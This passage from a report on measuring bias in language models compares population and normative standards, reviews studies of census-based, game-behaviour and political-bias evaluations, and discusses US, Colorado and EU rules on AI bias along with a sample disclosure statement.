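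If the norm is 0% agreement, a perfect learner never agrees, so there is no chance error to subtract. But a learner that agrees 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of never agreeing in 100 answers. If a 3% rate would be unacceptable, the tester needs more samples.

The choice of distance measure can also affect the result. In the study of economic opinions, the base models' sampled answers beat a baseline of equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by earth mover's distance, which takes the order of the options into account. The models often put answers in the wrong category but close to the right one. A developer who cares about the direction of opinion can accept such errors more easily than one who has to report exact shares.

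### A score of 42.81 that says little about the census

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, made an early attempt to score the same model against both kinds of standard. They built sentences pairing occupations from official statistics with 28 gendered words or phrases, such as "she" and "the uncle", then hid the gendered part and measured which gender the model predicted. The models are now obsolete, but scores like these can still mislead in the same way.

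The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the same category as the official figures do: mostly female (over 55% women), mostly male (over 55% men) or balanced. The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's own share of women is between 45% and 55%, regardless of the actual workforce. The descriptive score concerns jobs rather than opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions.

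On American occupations, RoBERTa-large scored 42.81 on the descriptive measure and 0.31 on the normative one. It would be natural to conclude that the model roughly follows the labour market and ignores the ideal of balance. But the breakdown by category rules that out:

| Category in the census | Contribution to RoBERTa-large's descriptive score |
|---|---|
| Mostly female | 42.81 |
| Mostly male | 0.00 |
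| Balanced | 0.00 |

The model's correct answers were all for mostly female occupations. A model that labelled every occupation "mostly female" would produce this pattern, and its score would equal the share of such occupations in the list. Touileb and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it fits the result for the smaller RoBERTa model, which also scored exactly 42.81, all of it from the same category. The two French models were right only about mostly male occupations.

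So the higher score is not evidence that RoBERTa-large tracks the census. It beats random guessing among three categories, which would score about 33, but always answering "female" would too. The best model on the American data, BERT-large, scored 48.88 and got some answers right in all three categories. If a constant answer would score 42.81, BERT-large did only about 6 points better.

Very different models can get the same score on any single measure. As with scores for matching opinion, the tester should compare the result with the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, then break it down to see where any improvement comes from.

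Pooled scores can also hide departures from the norm, as in the earlier case of engineers and nurses, so Huang and colleagues calculate evenness for each statistic before averaging. For the population standard, measures such as Population Fidelity extend the breakdown to many groups at once. A norm sometimes requires different treatment, and difference awareness measures whether the learner recognises when it does.

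### Predicting what people do

A large comparison of base and post-trained models suggests that post-training can move a model away from how people actually behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, took 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, and had them predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds:

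- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round.
- In persuasion, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's messages about a product's quality.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price, and either could leave to trade with someone else.
- In the matrix games, people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a coordination game in which the two players prefer different outcomes.

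At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, then read the probabilities it assigned to tokens such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices. For each type of game, they excluded pairs of models if either put too little probability on the permitted answers or if neither predicted people even moderately well. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

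| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The last two rows come from separate datasets, one of 2,416 matrix games that people played only once and the other of 1,001 choices between two gambles. In both, the post-trained models usually predicted people's choices better.

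The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round, before the players had any history, the post-trained model was better in 61 of 93 bargaining comparisons. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 of 86. In negotiation and persuasion, post-trained models also led in the first round and fell behind afterwards, though their early leads were small.

Prompt format does not explain the result. Base models kept an advantage of about five to one whether both models got plain text or both got the post-trained model's chat format. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do. But the comparisons are not independent, because 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models. All the models have downloadable weights, so the leading closed models might behave differently. The people were also playing against language models, although most did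 not know it.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias". Raters reward replies they approve of, so the model learns to predict behaviour that people endorse, but in repeated games people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Preference collapse would have this effect because it removes the less approved answers first. The selective pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that post-training damages a model's general ability, because that should have made its predictions worse everywhere.

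Shapira and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from one-shot games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, while the correlation for models' predictions averaged 0.41 after post-training and 0.28 for base models. So post-training moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium, which in these games is also fairly close to what people do. They acknowledge that textbooks and other training data discuss such games at length, which may help the post-trained models.

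A post-trained model could, however, predict every game-theoretic equilibrium correctly and still favour male applicants. The word "normative" covers both the choice that serves a player's interests and the choice that other people would applaud, and the study's equilibrium measure captures only the first. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which raters who approve of cooperation would presumably dislike. Neither sense of "normative" requires equal treatment of men and women.

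The results also don't show how far the model is from the population. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a model whose predictions were all 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation. A developer who wants simulated players to accept offers as often as real people do would also have to compare acceptance rates.

### Knowing what people do and acting like them

The game results fit the opinion results, in which base models were better at emulation. But post-trained models were mostly better at estimation on opinions, and Shapira and colleagues read only token probabilities. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a post-trained model has lost its knowledge of how people bargain or could still report it if asked what percentage of players accept an offer. The opinion results make the second plausible. This would be easy to test, and a developer should do so before replacing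 a post-trained model with a base model, which is harder to use for almost everything else.

The two studies differ on when base models have the advantage. Survey questions have no opponent and no earlier rounds, yet base models still gave better sampled answers, so a lack of history isn't enough to make post-trained models better predictors. Perhaps it matters more whether people's answers follow a rule that a model could learn from textbooks, as they partly do in simple games but not in opinions about taxes. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

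### Far from the population and still unfair

Post-training that moves a model away from the population does not necessarily move it closer to equal treatment, so a developer has to measure the two separately. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) show why in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They asked four models from 2024 to write short profiles of people. The prompts gave only a sex, an ethnicity or a generation, or a name that suggested one. Each profile had to include the person's politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class.

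Their stereotype score measures how much the profiles differ between groups, with equality as the ideal. For sex, ethnicity and age, they take the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two groups, then average the three values. The score is 0 if every group gets the same mix of profiles. The deviation score compares the model with the real population. It is the share of statistical tests in which the model's figures differ significantly from American statistics.

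GPT-4o mini's scores came apart in both directions when the prompt named the group:

| Attribute | Stereotype score | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.039 | 0.889 |
| Religion | 0.687 | 0.292 |

The model described nearly everyone as liberal, so it treated the groups almost alike and misrepresented all of them. It described every white, black and Hispanic person as Christian and 98% of Asian people as Buddhist. A developer who looked only at the deviation score would think the model handled religion far better than politics.

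The low deviation score for religion is also partly an artefact. The score counts statistically significant differences but ignores their size, and each group had only 50 profiles. If 1% of a group belongs to some religion, 50 accurate profiles would include an average of 0.5 members of it, so leaving that religion out cannot register as a significant difference. A model that ignores small categories will appear more accurate the more of them a test includes. Total variation distance avoids this problem because it measures the size of the error.

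A model that matched the population perfectly would still have a stereotype score above 0, because real groups differ in their religion and politics. Wang, Brignac and colleagues caution that the population figures used to calculate their deviation score may reflect societal bias.

### Reading the two distances together

Before judging a result, the tester should calculate the distance between the two standards. By the triangle inequality, a learner's distances from the population and from the norm must add up to at least that much. In the running example, the standards are 30 points apart, so if "near" means within 5 points, no single set of answers can be near both. A tester who finds otherwise has probably combined stated estimates with sampled advice.

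When a model is far from both the population's views and the normative standard, the tester should check whether it lies between them or beyond both. The corrections toward the two standards conflict if the model is between them, but start in the same direction if it is beyond both.

| Distance from the population | Distance from the norm | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | The public largely accepts the norm, or errors for different groups cancel out | Check each group and topic, then test a question on which the public and the norm disagree |
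| Near | Far | The learner reproduces the public's views, or a constant answer or even split happens to match them | Compare it with those simple baselines; if it passes, use it to describe opinion, and train it towards the norm before it gives advice |
| Far | Near | Training towards the norm worked, or preference collapse exaggerated a majority that already favoured the norm | Test a question on which most people reject the norm, and ask for a stated estimate to check that the learner still knows what the public thinks |
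| Far | Far | The learner lies between the standards, leans further than the public does, or gives the same answer to everything | Read the raw answers, reorder the options, and find the direction of the error before retraining |

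## Saying which standard was used, and meeting legal definitions of bias

A developer who has measured how far a learner departs from the population's views and from a normative standard still faces buyers, regulators and courts that define bias in their own ways. Some definitions concern what a model tells its users, and others concern what happens to people when somebody acts on its output, so a learner can meet one definition and fail another.

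### The American procurement order

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

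Truth-seeking is a standard of accuracy about the world. When the question is about public opinion, it gives the same result as the population standard, so a learner asked how many adults agree with the jobs statement must answer 30%. But the order does not require a model's own opinions to match anyone's, so a developer whose model endorsed the statement 30% of the time could not cite the survey as a defense. Neutrality is a normative standard because it sets out how a model should behave whatever the public thinks.

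Under the order, some normative debiasing counts as a bias to be removed. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and its first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, much as Google's did. Brookings contrasts this with the Biden administration's emphasis on preventing unlawful discrimination in the government's use of AI. But the order's definition of DEI also includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex. The order is therefore much more compatible with a rule that changing an applicant's sex must never change the advice than with a norm of equal shares.

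The two principles can also conflict. The definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but a model summarising research on hiring discrimination may have to use those concepts to describe the research truthfully.

A developer who trains a learner to reject the jobs statement has intentionally built in a judgment. It is unclear whether an agency would call equal treatment of men and women "ideological". But the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing their specifications, evaluations or system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), so publishing the norm is safer than leaving it unpublished.

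The implementing guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers any language model that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it, so it applies to a learner that only answers questions as well as one that helps make decisions about people. It doesn't cover sales to private customers, and it is optional for national security systems and for models that agencies get under free open-source licences.

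The guidance sets no test or pass mark. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the guidance gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism matters more here, because two vendors could measure bias by incompatible definitions and both submit acceptable documents.

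A vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance runs until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

### Colorado's law and the federal objection

The Colorado General Assembly started from discrimination law in *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which defined algorithmic discrimination as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of their age, race, sex or another protected characteristic. This standard is normative and doesn't depend on what Coloradans think, for example about men's claim to jobs. The act would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care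 to prevent such discrimination.

The act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. It exempted a chatbot that gave people information if its use policy prohibited discriminatory content and nobody relied on it for such a decision.

A second executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), objected that Colorado's act might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. The law firm ZwillGen calls this a notable reversal, because the commission's earlier guidance had treated algorithmic bias itself as a legal risk for companies.

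Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The government had never before intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The objection about false results applies to changing a model's forecasts, but not to changing the decisions based on them. Suppose a lender's model correctly forecasts that 8% of applicants in one group and 5% in another will default. If the lender makes the model report 5% for both, it falsifies a forecast. But it could keep both forecasts and accept somewhat riskier loans, so that more people in the first group qualify. This would shrink the difference in approvals while keeping the forecasts accurate.

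The objection therefore holds against a company that distorts predictions to meet an anti-discrimination rule, but it is much weaker against the rule itself, because a decision to lend or hire is neither true nor false. In the running example, an AI would be making a false statement if it reported that 0% of adults agree, but not if it declined to advise a manager to prefer the man. Colorado's definition also covered only unlawful impacts, so a difference between groups was not automatically a breach.

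The government's constitutional argument is about equal protection and has little to do with accuracy. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption was for widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The government's complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also claimed that the act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI". Someone who thinks equal treatment means ignoring group membership will think it wrong to adjust a system by group, even if every output is accurate. This is a dispute between two normative standards, and a developer cannot resolve it with better data.

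The 2024 act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly repealed it and replaced it with *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It also omits the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

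The new act does not define bias, and the standard comes from existing discrimination law. Developers and the companies using their systems can be liable under that law according to their share of the fault, and complying with the act is no defence. A company that uses an automated system in a decision about someone's job or home must tell that person beforehand. If the outcome is adverse, it must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The right to correction covers facts but not predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore correct a wrong date of employment, but to challenge a prejudiced ranking she would need the human review or a discrimination claim.

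An ordinary chatbot remains outside the new act if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about people and its use policy prohibits using its content for such decisions. The old exemption depended on a policy against discriminatory content. Under the new exemption, a chatbot could endorse the jobs statement in every answer and still be outside the act.

Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the act, and that the state's attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. As of early December, companies must comply by 1 January, but it is uncertain when enforcement will begin.

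### Representative data and discrimination checks in the European Union

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act uses both kinds of standard. It sets a population standard by requiring the data behind a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom it will be used. This standard applies to people's characteristics rather than their opinions. The article also sets a normative standard by requiring providers to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take measures to prevent and mitigate them.

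Suppose a provider trains a hiring tool on the records of 1,000 past applicants. Half are women, and their ages and regions match those of the applicants the tool will assess, so the data are representative. But if employers hired 40% of the men and only 20% of equally qualified women, the tool will learn to prefer men. The provider could address the discrimination and keep the sample just as representative by keeping every record and asking reviewers to judge the applications again with names and sexes removed.

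The requirements are harder to combine when the data are opinions. If the provider trained the tool on a representative sample of adults' views, changing the share who agree with the jobs statement from 30% to 0% would make the sample unrepresentative. The provider's best answer is probably that a hiring tool doesn't need the public's opinion of who deserves a job, because the standard for data under Article 10 depends on the system's purpose.

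High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to education, so Article 10 applies to a value learner sold for one of these uses but not to a general chatbot asked about the jobs statement. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including documenting how they looked for identifiable biases in their data. The Act became law in 2024, and Article 10 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a provider should check the current consolidated text.

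Complying with one government's rules can create paperwork with another. The American guidance lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations, which would include Colorado's and the EU's.

The table applies the three sets of rules to four invented learners. The entries are inferences from the wording, not rulings.

| Learner | US order, if an agency buys it | Colorado from 2027 | EU Article 10 |
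|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that always rejects the jobs statement, under an unpublished norm | May fail neutrality | Outside the act | Outside the article |
| Chatbot that tells users no adults agree with the statement | Fails truth-seeking | Outside the act | Outside the article |
| Hiring tool that prefers the man in 30% of ties | Probably fails, because the order counts sex discrimination as DEI | Covered; discrimination law applies | Covered; probably fails the discrimination check |
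| Hiring tool that ignores sex but marks down career breaks, which more women have | Probably passes | Covered; liable if the impact is unlawful | Covered; the provider must examine the effect and mitigate it if it could be unlawful |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. For each topic, the prompts ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

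- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when both are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

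Anthropic published a different test a month later. It gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as a request for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and willing. The test had separate scores for how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

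| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

An Anthropic model graded its own company's products, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Differences of a point or two at the top of the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same even-handedness scores, but they scored 46% and 28% on the same test's measure of acknowledging opposing views. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the definitions now matter more than the ranking.

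The two companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI scored each answer against an ideal of objectivity, while Anthropic's main measure compared two answers with each other. A model that was equally scornful of liberal and conservative users would be even-handed by Anthropic's main measure but would lose points in OpenAI's test for dismissing users. Neither test used a survey, so they could not show how close a model is to the public's views. Neither test checks whether a model treats job applicants alike, so a vendor could submit an excellent score from either one to an American agency and still sell a hiring tool that breaks discrimination law in Colorado.

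### What kind of standard even-handedness is

Even-handedness doesn't depend on the size of political groups, so it isn't a population standard, even though it concerns the views of real groups. In the World Values Survey, Americans who disagreed with the jobs statement outnumbered those who agreed by about 17 to one, but an even-handed model would still take equal care over an essay for either side.

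Let *h*(A) be the quality of the model's help for someone arguing one side, and *h*(B) its quality for someone arguing the other. Even-handedness requires

*h*(A) = *h*(B)

This equation includes neither the population's share, *p*, nor *q*, the share of answers in which the learner itself agrees. Even-handedness is therefore a normative standard, but its ideal is equal treatment of arguments and the people who make them, rather than of men and women. A learner could reject the jobs statement whenever asked its opinion and still help both sides equally well with their essays. It might lose points in OpenAI's test, though, if the testers counted the statement as political, because they treat giving a political opinion as a fault.

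Popularity does matter when a tester chooses which views count as sides. A tester might reasonably include a pair of prompts about taxes and leave out one about whether the Earth is flat. The jobs statement is harder to classify, because an American tester might leave it out as a fringe prejudice, while an Egyptian tester would have to treat it as the majority view. Anthropic took its pairs from American politics, where having two parties makes opposing views easy to pair, but many countries have five or six parties and no obvious pairs. A developer who claims a model is even-handed should therefore publish the list of topics and the rule for choosing them.

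Even-handedness also suits only some requests. It is a good norm when someone wants help with a debate speech. But if a manager asks which of two equally qualified applicants to hire, an AI that argued with equal care for preferring the man and for preferring the woman would not be treating the applicants equally.

### What to disclose

A developer can't satisfy every definition of bias, but can state which one a learner was built to meet. A short public statement should cover six items. The first two are the reference population and the date of measurement, since the survey target depends on both.

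The third is the norm and its source, so that anyone who thinks the norm imposes a contested view can see whether it comes from a statute, a public consultation or the company's own convictions. The fourth is the weight or cap, with the formula that uses any weight. The fifth is which types of question each standard covers. The sixth is who decided, so that people who disagree know whom to contact.

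Here is such a statement for the running example, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference population | All adults living in the country, not the product's users or paid raters |
| Date of measurement | March 2026: a weighted national survey with an effective size of 1,200, in which 30% agreed that "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women", give or take 2.6 points |
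| Norm and source | Men and women have an equal claim to a job, as in the country's employment equality act |
| Weight or cap | When reporting opinion, the norm has no weight. When speaking for itself, the learner may agree in at most 5% of replies |
| Question types covered | The survey governs questions about what people think. The norm governs advice and the learner's own opinions. Requests for arguments get equal care on both sides. Fiction follows the user's instructions. Unclear questions get the survey figure and the norm, each labelled |
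| Who decided | The company's policy board, in May 2026, after a public consultation. The board answers objections in writing and will review the norm in May 2027 |

Putting this statement where users could easily find it would help the developer meet the American order's transparency requirement. It would not prevent liability for a hiring tool in Colorado, because liability there depends on what happened to the applicant.

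The entries are specific enough for outsiders to check. Someone could ask the learner for its own opinion of the jobs statement in 1,000 fresh conversations and count the replies that agree. A learner exactly at the 5% cap would agree about 50 times and would reach 65 only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that the company had missed its standard.
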